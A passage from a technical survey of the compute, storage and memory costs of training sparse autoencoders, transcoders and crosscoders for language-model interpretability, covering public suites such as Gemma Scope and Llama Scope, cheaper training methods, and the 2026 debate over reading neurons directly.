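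Saving activations makes sense if the researchers expect to reuse them. The team calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than generating them again. Storing them also let the team retrain SAEs with different settings at any time. Generating activations during training would have been better if the team had known every setting in advance or had lacked fast disks.

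Reading the stored activations back from disk is itself a bottleneck. A batch of 4,096 activations is about 59 megabytes, so a single training run that processes one batch every 45 milliseconds reads about 1.3 gigabytes per second. Several runs usually train on the same site at once, so the team built servers that read each batch from disk once and pass it to all of them.

He, Shu and colleagues (2024), a group based at Fudan University in Shanghai, trained 256 dictionaries on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B for *Llama Scope*. For each of the model's 32 layers, they trained SAEs at the same three kinds of site and a transcoder for the MLP, each in widths of about 33,000 and 131,000 features. The dictionaries have about 21 million features in total, two-thirds as many as in Gemma Scope.

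They did not save the activations to disk. The language model fills a buffer in memory with activations and shuffles it, the SAE trains on half of the buffer, and the model then refills it. He and colleagues estimated that saving the data first would have required about 2 terabytes of storage and a disk that reads at least 500 megabytes per second. With their method, one Nvidia A100 processor is enough to train an SAE on a model of this size. However, training an SAE of a second width at the same site requires generating the same activations again.

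Lower precision also saves space. He and colleagues used two bytes per number instead of four, which by itself would have halved Gemma Scope's storage. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, used one byte and then compressed the files. They reported that this shrank the stored activations for one training run from about 20 terabytes to 4. In their benchmark of storage formats, files shrank by at most 3.6 times, so 4 terabytes may be a little low. Rounding to one byte also introduced a 12.5 percent error in the activations.

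### Gemma Scope 2

In December 2025, Google DeepMind announced *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a larger suite for the five Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The company stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over 1 trillion parameters for the suite, more than 20 times the roughly 44 billion parameters in the five models combined.

Gemma Scope 2 covers the same three sites in every layer, with widths of about 16,000 and 262,000 features. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) also describes a transcoder for every layer. Some transcoders have a skip connection, a plain matrix from input to output that handles the part of the MLP's computation that needs no features. Every dictionary comes in a second version for the chat model.

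The storage is about five times that of the first suite, mostly because the models are larger. The largest, Gemma 3 27B, has 62 layers and activations of 5,376 numbers, compared with 42 layers and 3,584 numbers for Gemma 2 9B. The paper does not give token counts, but it describes the method as largely unchanged, so 8 billion tokens at four bytes per number is a reasonable guess. With four saved activations per layer (the three SAE sites and the transcoder's input), the five models would then need about 83 petabytes, just over half of it for the 27B model. Chat data and longer runs for the widest dictionaries could account for the rest of the storage.

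### Why dictionaries that span layers cost more

CLTs and crosscoders share features between layers, so a concept that persists through ten layers does not need ten features. A crosscoder is an SAE that reconstructs the activations of several layers together. Sharing features makes the resulting circuits smaller and easier to read.

According to McDougall and colleagues, each training example has to contain activations from every layer, so the input grows in proportion to the number of layers. The numbers of decoders and weights grow with the square of the number of layers. The computation does too if the code uses every weight for every token.

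For a model with L layers, activations of length D and F features per layer, Draye and colleagues give the number of parameters as:

parameters = (L(L − 1)/2 + L) × F × D

The first term counts decoders from each layer to each later one, and the second counts one encoder per layer. For Llama-3.2-1B, with 16 layers, activations of 2,048 numbers and 98,304 features per layer, the formula gives 27.4 billion parameters. It leaves out the 16 decoders that write to a feature's own layer, which bring the count to 30.6 billion. Ordinary transcoders with the same number of features would have 6.4 billion, about a fifth as many.

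The gap widens quickly with model size. With 32 features per activation dimension, the ratio used in the library's training runs, a CLT for Gemma 3 27B would have about 1.9 trillion parameters. At four bytes each, the weights alone would fill the memory of more than 90 H100s, and training would need additional working memory.

McDougall and colleagues describe three ways to make training practical:

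1. **Sparse kernels.** These are a variant of the routines with which Gao and colleagues skipped inactive features in their GPT-4 dictionary. If 50 features in the whole dictionary are active on a token, each one writes to at most L layers, so the computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square. The number of stored weights stays the same.
2. **Splitting the weights across devices.** Each device holds some of the features and computes their part of the reconstruction, and the devices then add the parts together. The more usual arrangement gives every device a full copy of the weights and a different share of the data. That would require the devices to exchange updates for every weight after each step, and a large CLT would not fit on one device anyway.
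3. **Starting from single-layer models.** The team first trained ordinary dictionaries, which are easier to run in parallel, and used their features as the starting weights. Simply joining the dictionaries together gave many duplicates. The team therefore went through the layers in order, and for each feature they kept, they ruled out the most similar feature in each later layer. Training then began with many features active and reduced the number over 50,000 steps.

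The decoder directions in one crosscoder stayed fairly close to their starting values throughout training, which suggests that single-layer features are a good approximation of the features a multi-layer dictionary learns. The paper does not report how much time this saved.

It is also unclear how much the released dictionaries gained from sparse kernels. The paper's introduction presents sparse kernels as the solution to the quadratic computation. But according to an appendix, the team released only JumpReLU dictionaries, in which a feature switches on when it passes its own learned threshold, and did not find it worthwhile to extend sparse kernels to that design. Sparse kernels are easiest to use when the number of active features is fixed in advance, as in TopK, whereas with JumpReLU it varies. However, the appendix also describes training multi-layer models with a variant of TopK and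 then converting them to JumpReLU.

Even with these measures, Google DeepMind released full CLTs only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For all five sizes, it released crosscoders that cover four layers, at about 25, 50, 65 and 85 percent of the model's depth. If features write to their own layer and later ones, four layers need ten decoders, while all 62 layers of the 27B model would need 1,953.

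### How long a CLT takes to train

Draye and colleagues published timings for two small models, both on one machine with eight H100s. They describe the Llama run as the first open-source training of a CLT on a model with a billion parameters.

| | GPT-2 | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Features per layer | 24,576 | 65,536 |
| Training tokens | 209 million | 307 million |
| Time on eight H100s | 5 h 04 min | 17 h 35 min |
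| GPU-hours | about 41 | about 141 |
| Variance explained | 0.75 | 0.746 |

These runs are affordable for a university group, but the dictionaries leave a quarter of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained. In the GPT-2 run, the explained variance peaked early, then fell as the training program raised the penalty on active features, and the number of dead features grew. The runs also used few tokens. At the same speed, training the Llama CLT on 8 billion tokens, the number used for most Gemma Scope SAEs, would take about 3,700 GPU-hours.

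The library reduces the decoder's work in a way that also suits JumpReLU. It measures how many features are active in each batch and switches to sparse decoding when that is faster. With 32 features per activation dimension, sparse decoding is faster below about 100 active features. The Llama run reached that level a third of the way through training.

Ordinary transcoders take much less computing power. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) trained five transcoders on all layers of Gemma 3 4B in about 140 GPU-hours on H200s, which have more memory than H100s but similar speed. The single CLT took about as many GPU-hours for a model a quarter of the size, although the training settings differed. Earlier trial runs on one layer of Gemma 3 4B took about 300 GPU-hours, about twice as many as training on all layers.

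### What a public suite saves, and when it stops being useful

A public suite spares other researchers both the final training runs and the trial runs. When Anthropic released its open-source tool for tracing circuits, it noted that the tool produces its graphs for Gemma with transcoders from Gemma Scope. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), a study of safety behaviour in different languages, used Gemma Scope for all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B but trained 60 SAEs of its own for a Llama model and a Qwen model. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) used about 800 GPU-hours on Nvidia's B200 processors to train and debug its transcoders. With those transcoders, other researchers can repeat the remaining experiments on a single workstation processor.

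| Suite | Models | Trained for every layer | Widths at every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | SAEs at three sites | 16,000, and 66,000 or 131,000 |
| Llama Scope (2024) | Llama-3.1-8B | SAEs at three sites, transcoders | 33,000 and 131,000 |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | SAEs at three sites, transcoders | 16,000 and 262,000 |
| Qwen-Scope (2026) | seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | SAEs on the residual stream | 33,000 to 131,000 |

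The newest of these, from Alibaba's Qwen Team, is described in *Qwen-Scope* (2026) and contains 544 SAEs, counting each layer, width and sparsity level separately. The Qwen Team also used the features to develop its own models, for instance to make them slip into Chinese less often when answering in English.

A suite works only for the model it was trained on and for close relatives of that model. Each feature is a direction in one layer's activations, so a direction of 3,584 numbers cannot be compared with a residual stream of 5,376. Even when two models have activations of the same length, separate training runs generally put the same concept in different directions. Gemma 3 therefore needed a new suite, which came out nine months after the model.

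Chat versions are an exception, because developers make them by training an existing base model further. Lieberum and colleagues found that SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B raised the chat version's prediction loss only slightly more than SAEs trained on the chat version did. Zhengfu He and colleagues found much the same for Llama. At one middle layer, their base-model SAE raised the loss by 0.162 in the base model and by 0.090 in the chat model. They cautioned that the smaller increase may only mean that chat tasks are less sensitive to errors.

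The SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma reconstructed the chat model's activations somewhat less well than the loss figures suggest. Lieberum and colleagues guessed that chat training mostly changes how strongly the model uses its existing features but also adds a few new ones, which have little effect on next-token prediction. Someone studying refusals or deception might need those new features. For Gemma Scope 2, the team therefore continued training each base-model SAE on conversations in which the chat model answered real users' prompts. This converged faster than training from scratch, and because the features keep their places in the dictionary, researchers can compare the two versions one feature at a time.

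## Cheaper ways to train sparse autoencoders

Training an SAE takes compute to produce the activations and to fit the dictionary to them. A method that speeds up one of these steps saves little when most of the compute goes to the other.

### Activations or dictionary

Dense training takes about 12 × F × D FLOPs per token, as calculated earlier, and a forward pass takes about two FLOPs per parameter. For a model with P parameters, the two are equal when

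F = P ÷ 6D

For a model with 8 billion parameters and activations of 4,096 numbers, training a sparse autoencoder with about 325,000 features takes as much computation as the forward passes that supply its activations. Training one with 33,000 features takes a tenth as much computation as the forward passes, and training one with 34 million takes about 100 times as much.

The crossover depends on how the researcher sets up the run. When one forward pass supplies activations for every layer, the total computation is A + L × T, where A is the computation for the activations, T is the computation for training one SAE, and L is the number of layers (Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues, 2024, *Group-SAE*). For the same 8-billion-parameter model, assuming 32 layers, the crossover moves as follows.

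| Setup | Crossover width of each SAE |
|---|---|
| One SAE, full forward pass | 325,000 |
| One SAE at the middle layer, forward pass stopped there | 163,000 |
| One SAE, code that skips inactive features at its theoretical best | 1.95 million |
| One dense SAE at each of the 32 layers | 10,000 |

A group training one modest SAE on one layer uses most of its compute to generate activations, while a company training a full suite of SAEs, or one very wide one, uses most of it to train the SAEs themselves.

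Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, timed a run of the first kind on Mistral-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters. Producing activations for a million tokens took about 25 times as long as training their dictionary of 32,768 directions on them. This measurement is plausible because it falls between the formula's ratios of about 9 for dense training and about 54 for code that skips every inactive feature. However, they ran the whole model to get activations from layer 8 of 32, and stopping at layer 8 would have cut the ratio to about 6.

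### Routing activations to small dictionaries

For wide dictionaries, the largest remaining computation is the encoder, which has to check every feature on every token. Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid this by borrowing the mixture-of-experts design from language models. A Switch SAE works like this:

1. The F features are divided among N small SAEs, called experts.
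2. A router, which is a matrix with D × N weights, gives each expert a probability for the current activation.
3. Only the most probable expert encodes the activation, keeps its k strongest features and builds the reconstruction.
4. The program multiplies the reconstruction by that expert's probability, which lets training adjust the router.
5. An extra term in the loss pushes the router to spread activations evenly over the experts.

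The computation becomes:

training FLOPs per token ≈ 12 × D × F ÷ N + 6 × D × N

With 64 experts, the 34-million-feature dictionary would take about 26 billion FLOPs per token instead of 1.65 trillion. This is only 1.6 times the forward pass, so computing the activations would again account for a large share of the total.

Mudide and colleagues trained Switch SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small and found that they often reached the same reconstruction error as TopK SAEs with about a tenth of the compute. With the same number of features, though, they were consistently worse than TopK SAEs, seemingly because some features were duplicated. Only one expert runs on each token, so a feature that is useful alongside many others has to exist in several experts. Between 5 and 10 percent of the Switch SAE features had a near-copy elsewhere in the dictionary, compared with none in the TopK SAEs.

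The loss of quality also depends on which part of the model the autoencoder is trained on. The gap was small on the residual stream. At one layer of Gemma 2 2B, for example, the Switch SAE explained 95.5 percent of the variance and TopK explained 96.1 percent. The gap was much larger on attention and MLP outputs, which matter more for tracing circuits.

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Redundancy* that a Switch SAE with 24,576 features did not beat a TopK SAE that had only 768 features and used the same compute per token. This was a harsh test because each expert in the Switch SAE also had only 768 features, no more than the number of dimensions in a GPT-2 activation. Mudide and colleagues gave each expert 24,576 features in their comparison at equal compute, and there the Switch SAE did better.

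Xu and colleagues address this by running two or more smaller experts on each token and keeping the k strongest features across all of them. They also amplify the differences among each expert's encoder weights. With 32 to 128 active features, their method had 37 to 43 percent lower reconstruction error than the next-best design for the same compute. Running more than two experts brought little further improvement. They trained their autoencoders only on GPT-2.

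In *The Router Already Knows*, Bistras and Johnson (2026) used the router already built into Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which sends each token to 8 of 128 experts at every layer. They gave each expert its own dictionary of 512 features, so each token was checked against only 4,096 of the 65,536 features. At one layer, this explained 51.8 percent of the variance in the experts' outputs, compared with 48.1 percent for a control that checked all the features. The design needed a sixteenth of the control's encoder computation but took 10 to 16 percent more chip time. They suspect the overhead of sending data to many small dictionaries, but did not confirm this. They trained on only 10 million tokens and did not test whether the features were interpretable.

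*Kronecker factorization* is another way to shrink the encoder. In *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), each feature's activation is the square root of the product of two simpler activations, so a feature is active only when both of them are. Pairing m directions of one kind with n of another lets m + n encoder directions produce m × n features. On Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma 2 2B, this method used far fewer encoder weights, with a small change in explained variance.

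### Using fewer bits per number

Memory limits how many features an SAE trained on one graphics processor can have. An SAE with 1,048,576 features on Gemma 2 2B has about 4.8 billion weights. The usual training algorithm, Adam, stores four numbers for each weight: the weight itself, its gradient and two running averages of past gradients. At 32 bits each, these take about 72 gibibytes (GiB) of the 79 available on an H100, which leaves too little room for everything else.

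*How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, a Goodfire experiment by chanind-goodfire, stores each weight in 16 bits and each running average in 8. It also recomputes the feature activations in blocks instead of storing them all. Together, these changes cut peak memory for a million features to 45.5 GiB, or 56.5 GiB with Gemma on the same processor.

The million-feature run lasted 200 steps, or about 800,000 tokens, so it shows that the dictionary fits in memory but not that its features are good. At 0.78 seconds per step, training on 8 billion tokens would take one H100 about 18 days. Lower precision makes the operations faster but does not reduce their number. At 262,144 features, where full precision still fits, a step took 0.127 seconds at lower precision and 0.179 seconds at full precision.

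On 113 classification tasks, SAEs with 32,768 features and 8-bit averages did about as well as full-precision ones. But training had left out the first token of each text, where Gemma's activations are almost 14 times as large as usual, and on these tokens the 8-bit SAEs' reconstruction error was 23 times that of the full-precision ones. Stochastic rounding, which rounds each number up or down at random so that small updates are not always lost, reduced the error to about twice that of full precision and added 1.6 percent to the time per step. With 4-bit averages, the classification scores also fell.

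8-bit averages caused a different problem in SAEs that learn a threshold for each feature. About 70 features were active per token, compared with 17 at full precision. The updates to the thresholds were so small that rounding removed most of them. Keeping the thresholds' averages at full precision largely solved this in a shorter test with a single run.

These experiments covered one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-3B, and chanind-goodfire measured quality only up to 524,288 features.

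### Sharing an SAE between layers, or starting from an existing one

Neighbouring layers have similar residual streams, so Ghilardi and colleagues train one SAE for each group of similar layers. They measure the average angle between the activations of every pair of layers and group the closest layers together, using as few groups as they can while keeping the layers in each group similar enough. They train each SAE on a billion activations, taken at random from the layers in its group.

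On three Pythia models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters, sharing SAEs between layers saved 42 to 54 percent of the FLOPs. The share of variance left unexplained rose by about 1.5 percentage points. Training a smaller SAE for every layer with the same total compute gave worse results. For the largest model, it raised the prediction loss by 8.1 percent, compared with 6.4 percent for the shared SAEs. Sharing reduces the compute for training dictionaries but not for forward passes, so it helps most when SAEs are needed for every layer. It would not help a researcher who needs only one layer.

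An SAE can also start from one trained on a smaller model. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) describes a learned map, or stitch, between the residual streams of two models, which transfers the smaller model's SAE to the larger model for further training. In tests on pairs of Pythia and GPT-2 models, this took 30 to 50 percent fewer FLOPs than training from scratch at high levels of explained variance, including the FLOPs used for the stitch. Google DeepMind similarly started its multi-layer dictionaries from single-layer ones.

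A short finetune improves a sparse autoencoder (SAE) but does not reduce the computation needed to train it. SAEs normally learn only to reconstruct activations, although researchers also want the model's predictions to stay nearly the same when the reconstruction replaces the activation. End-to-end training adds the change in predictions to the loss. Each training step then needs two forward passes and a backward pass through the language model, about four times the computation of one forward pass. Researchers also can't stop the forward pass at the middle layer or reuse activations to train other SAEs. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) calculates that for six SAEs at the middle layer, these differences multiply the activation compute by up to 4 × 2 × 6 = 48.

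Karvonen instead uses the end-to-end loss for only the last 25 million training tokens. On Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, this cut the extra prediction loss by 20 to 50 percent and generally matched full end-to-end training in about half the time, though it did worse with only 20 active features per token. On a wider set of interpretability tests, some scores rose and others fell.

### Giving a concept several directions

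The methods so far assume that each concept has one direction. Dalili and Mahdavi found that Mistral-7B's activations for the twelve months form a ring, and that moving an activation around it changes which month the model predicts. A standard SAE needs many features to cover such a ring, each responding to part of it, so Dalili and Mahdavi gave each feature a group of up to eight directions and made whole groups compete to be active.

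They argue that this should need fewer training tokens, and so fewer forward passes. Their proof covers one concept in isolation. Suppose the concept fills d dimensions and a standard SAE may use only one direction for it on each token. To reach a relative error of ε, the SAE needs a number of directions that grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^(d−1), and training needs examples for each one. The number of examples needed to estimate the whole subspace grows only as (1/ε)².

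For a ring, which lies in a two-dimensional subspace (d = 2), the proof guarantees no saving. The advantage is clear only when d is about four or more. It also disappears if the SAE can use d directions at once, because these would cover the subspace exactly. The experiments do not settle whether there is a saving either, because Dalili and Mahdavi trained all the dictionaries in their main comparison on the same 300 million tokens.

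The grouped design found better features in some respects. In GPT-2 small, an SAE's feature for a first letter sometimes stayed off because a narrower feature had taken over its role. This happened in 8.7 percent of cases with the grouped design and 21.4 percent with the best standard SAE. But its reconstructions were slightly worse, and automated labels predicted the groups' activity less well, scoring 83 percent compared with 86 to 88 percent.

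### Whether the savings reach rare concepts

By the earlier estimates, capturing concepts ten times as rare takes a dictionary about ten times as wide and 40 to 100 times as much compute. The savings from the methods above have to be compared with that increase.

| Method | Measured saving | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Switch SAE | about 10 times less compute at equal error | GPT-2 small |
| Low precision | 1.4 times faster, less than half the memory | Gemma 2 2B |
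| One SAE per group of layers | 42–54% of FLOPs | Pythia, up to 1 billion parameters |
| Starting from a smaller model's SAE | 30–50% of FLOPs | Pythia, GPT-2 |
| Short finetune | half the time of end-to-end training | Gemma 2 2B, Pythia-160M |
| Groups of directions | none measured | GPT-2 small, Mistral-7B |

None of these studies combined the first four savings. If the savings multiplied perfectly, they would reduce compute by a factor of about 35 to 60, roughly enough to offset one tenfold increase in width at the lower estimate. For a billion features in every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, the earlier estimate was 160 to 540 times the compute of pretraining. The same factor would reduce this to about 3 to 15 times.

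Routing is the one method that could change how computation grows with dictionary width. Widening the dictionary by adding experts of a fixed size barely raises the computation per token. Splitting a billion features among 1,000 experts would cut the encoder's work to a thousandth of a dense encoder's, and the estimate would fall to between 0.16 and 0.54 times the computation used in pretraining. But the largest Switch SAEs in Mudide and colleagues' main comparisons had about 200,000 features, and none had more than 128 experts. Feature duplication tended to get worse as they added experts. A billion features would also still need about 8 trillion weights per layer, enough to fill the memory of about 200 H100s at 16 bits per weight.

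A rare feature also has to be reliable once the dictionary contains it. Raising k lowers the reconstruction error without adding to the encoder's computation. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested how this affects rare features by checking whether the same features stayed active when texts were paraphrased. In GPT-2, raising k from 32 to 128 reduced the reconstruction error but cut the share of rare features that stayed active from 64.5 to 49.7 percent. Dictionary width made little difference. The weakest selected features are close to the cutoff, so a small change in wording can push them below it. An extra training term that keeps features ranked above their closest competitors recovered about 9 percentage points. The "rare" features tested were active on 0.5 to 5 percent of tokens, thousands of times more often than a concept that appears once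 in a million.

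## Interpreting neurons directly instead of training a dictionary

Researchers train dictionaries because they think a network's own neurons are too hard to interpret. If they are wrong, they could avoid most of the compute described so far, because every forward pass already computes the neurons' activations. In 2026, several groups argued that neurons are far more interpretable than the field had assumed.

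### Why neurons may have looked unreadable

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on 15 October 2026, Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata argued for interpreting neurons directly. He had helped establish the opposite view. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he started the OpenAI project that in 2023 judged only about 2 percent of a language model's neurons readable.

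Cammarata's main example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers often cited it as proof that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes. The Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to fox faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

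Cammarata's essay, which Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes at length, gives several reasons why a neuron can seem to mix unrelated things. The researcher may have poor tools or a poor explanation, or the network may have learned badly because of its design or training data. A neuron may also have acquired related meanings as it learned, which Cammarata calls recursive generalisation. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He considers superposition a much less common cause than the field believed.

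Cammarata also finds that larger models learn narrower neurons. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic summary of Cammarata's essay, says researchers expected each neuron to match a noun, such as "red sports car". Cammarata would rather ask what a neuron lets through and what it blocks.

Interpreting neurons this way can take some investigation. In a frontier language model, Cammarata found a neuron that responded mostly to "pr" but also to some Bengali text and to web addresses written in Base64, a code that turns data into letters and digits. When he decoded the addresses, he found that they contained "pr" words.

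### What the 90 percent figure measures

From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of "neuron poles" have one main function, often with minor related ones. Another 7 percent or so have two related functions, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

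A pole appears to be one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Most recent language models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron compares its input x with two lists of learned weights:

activation = σ(gate · x) × (up · x)

σ is close to zero for negative inputs, so the neuron is strongly active only when gate · x is large and positive. The sign of its activation then depends on up · x. It is strongly positive when x points along gate + up and strongly negative when x points along gate − up. These two directions are nearly at right angles, so one neuron can act as two separate detectors.

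The best-documented audit covers an older model, GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 neurons. The Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata, using modern AI tools, examined a random sample of 500 neurons and judged that about 70 percent had one main meaning. For the Qwen audit, he published his estimates first and left the technical details to a companion paper, so outsiders could not check how he sampled or judged the poles. He expects AI agents to do much of this work at scale.

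Mowshowitz warns that the rise from 1.7 percent, the exact figure from 2023, to 90 percent is not a like-for-like comparison. The two numbers differ in at least three ways:

- **The test.** The 2023 project had GPT-4 write a description of each neuron and counted the neurons whose descriptions predicted their activations well. Cammarata's audits ask whether a neuron has one main job, and allow offshoots.
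- **The model.** The 1.7 percent is for GPT-2 XL, which dates from 2019, and the 90 percent is for a much larger and newer model.
- **The unit.** A neuron with one job for each sign has two jobs, but it counts as two clean poles.

The GPT-2 XL audit uses the same model, yet the share still rises from 1.7 to about 70 percent. A random sample of 500 has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the increase. Most of the apparent progress therefore comes from better tools and a looser standard, but these figures are not enough to separate their effects.

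### The critics

Mowshowitz quotes one observer who noticed that OpenAI staff in other fields were ecstatic about the essay, while interpretability researchers thought it was merely fine. Those researchers included Leo Gao, who led the work on GPT-4's dictionary. Mowshowitz calls the essay solid work that is overstated in some ways.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks it defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

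A determined reader can find a common thread in almost anything. Hyperdimensional illustrates Cammarata's method with an invented neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, and suggests the link is that Italy produces them all. To tell whether such a theme is real or a coincidence, researchers have to use it to predict how the neuron will respond to new inputs. The V-shape explanation has passed at least some tests of this kind, since it fits both the pool table and the snail's shell.

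Nanda also doubts that people could ever be sure they had the complete picture, even if every neuron had a clear label. The Hindustan Times describes his worry that a neuron for pointed objects might be harmless alone but form part of a dangerous plan when active together with a neuron for socks.

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Stepan Shabalin and Mateusz Piotrowski, October 2026) directly measures how much a dictionary adds beyond the neurons themselves, which about two weeks of debate over examples had not settled. It covers 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

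To compare neurons fairly with transcoder features, the researchers treated each neuron as two units, one per sign, and kept only the most active units on each token, typically about 50 to 64. They also looked for "neuron features", transcoder features whose encoder and decoder directions both closely match those of a single neuron.

These copies were common in the later layers. In one dictionary two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, neuron features made up 8.9 percent of the features but 63.8 percent of all feature activations. In Gemma 3 27B, the shares were 37.1 and 82.8 percent. Much of the increase is because the larger model has more neurons for a dictionary of the same width to copy.

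Neuron features also account for most of what the transcoders get right about the MLP's computation. The researchers compared how the MLP and the transcoder respond to small changes in the input. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, one transcoder scored about 0.3. Its neuron features alone also scored about 0.3, and all its other features together scored about 0.05.

In a second test, the researchers trained the same transcoder twice from different random starting weights and counted the features that appeared both times. At one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a dictionary with 32,000 features had about 9,800 of these stable features. A dictionary with a million had about 22,000, only 2.2 times as many for 32 times the width. For comparison, the layer has 20,480 neuron poles. If only stable features are worth having, most of the compute for the wider dictionary was wasted. However, this result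 applies to TopK transcoders. In dictionaries with learned thresholds, many features that did not match neurons were also stable, and the researchers did not investigate them.

Neurons did less well as a replacement for the MLP. The model's predictions were poor when the researchers kept only the strongest neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski fixed this by training one small matrix per layer to correct the output. The corrected neurons changed the model's predictions less than transcoders did, although they reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately. In Gemma 3 4B, each matrix has about 6.6 million weights, while a transcoder with 262,144 features has about 200 times as many.

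Transcoders were better at capturing specific concepts. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers checked whether the best-matching unit responded to the phrase. Transcoder features responded to 75.6 percent of the phrases, and neurons responded to almost none. Neurons were about as readable as transcoder features at their strongest activations but clearly less readable across their full range of activations. This partly supports Cammarata's critics, because a label that fits the strongest activations may describe the weaker ones poorly.

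Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends on the definition. One neuron in Gemma 3 4B responds to "red", but also to words about transparency, visibility, display and appearance. Shabalin and Piotrowski call it polysemantic, while Cammarata might call most of these one job with offshoots. Two transcoder features separate some of the neuron's meanings by combining it with other neurons, and one of these features responds only to the word "red".

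The authors list what the study cost in hours on H200 processors:

| Work | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Training transcoders | 665–790 |
| Saving activations for classification tests | about 75 |
| Building circuits | about 65 |
| Saving activations for readability tests | about 40 |
| Two-word phrases | about 30 |
| Case study of distress in Gemma 3 27B | about 9 |
| Other tests | under 12 |

The study tested whether transcoders are necessary, and training them took about three-quarters of the total. The readability tests also needed 50,000 to 80,000 calls to Claude, which acted as the judge. The researchers did not have people check the results systematically.

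The study also found that starting a transcoder's encoder weights from neuron directions instead of random ones sped up training and left fewer dead features. For mixture-of-experts models, the researchers advise against using transcoders. Gemma 4 26B-A4B has about 92,000 neurons per layer, more than four times as many as Gemma 3 27B, so a transcoder would have to be very large to offer much more detail than the neurons do.

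### Circuits made of neurons

Labels for single neurons do not explain how a network produces an answer. In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, showed that researchers can also trace circuits without a dictionary. They applied gradient-based methods, which others had used on transcoder features, to neurons. In some settings, the resulting circuits were as small and as faithful as those made of learned features. About a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model matched a verb to its subject.

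Shabalin and Piotrowski got more mixed results with attribution graphs, which show how units influenced one another and the output on one prompt. Graphs made from neurons accounted for less of the model's computation than graphs made from Gemma Scope's transcoders, but not less than graphs made from TopK transcoders.

Their distress case study looked at Gemma 3 27B, which sometimes produces distressed replies when a user keeps rejecting its answers to impossible arithmetic puzzles. The researchers traced the neurons involved and had a small Claude model pick out those related to apology and distress. Building the neuron circuit took about 3 GPU-hours, and finding the passages that activate the neurons most strongly took another 6.

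It can be hard to see what a neuron does from one prompt. *do we need sparsity afterall*, an exploratory post about Gemma 2 2B, found that neurons activated above a threshold on 10 to 25 percent of tokens. The neurons with the largest estimated effect on the output behaved in a more structured way, but it was impossible to predict this from a single prompt.

### Making the network itself sparse

Developers can also avoid dictionaries by training a network whose parts are easier to trace. OpenAI did this in *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025). Training forced most of the weights to zero, so each neuron connected to only a few others. The researchers then removed everything a model did not need for a simple task, such as closing a Python string with the matching quotation mark. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with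 the same prediction loss.

A weight-sparse model takes roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as an ordinary model of similar ability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply full matrices. The earlier estimate for giving every layer a billion-feature dictionary falls in the same range, so weight sparsity may not save any compute. Unlike a dictionary, it also increases the compute needed for every token the model serves. OpenAI's researchers could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far below the size of a production model.

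Sparse attention takes much less computing power because it can start from an existing model. In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Draye, Lei and colleagues trained existing models further, with a penalty on attention connections and a constraint that kept the prediction loss near its original level. In models with up to a billion parameters, well under 1 percent of the connections remained, and some circuits had up to 100 times fewer edges. The MLPs stay as they were, so researchers still have to read their neurons or train transcoders for them. The changed model may also compute its answers differently from the original, so its circuits are a reliable guide only if the developer deploys the changed model.

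### The costs that remain

Reading neurons directly avoids the compute needed to train dictionaries. By the formula used earlier, training one transcoder with 262,144 features for each of Gemma 3 27B's 62 layers would take about 4,700 GPU-hours in total, assuming 8 billion training tokens. Monitoring also takes less compute, because no encoder has to run on every token.

Labelling is cheaper for neurons than for transcoder features because there are fewer to label. Gemma 3 27B has about 2.7 million neuron poles, a sixth as many as the 16 million features in that set of transcoders. Researchers still have to collect activations and pay for automated labelling of each pole. The number of poles grows with the network, and mixture-of-experts models have especially many.

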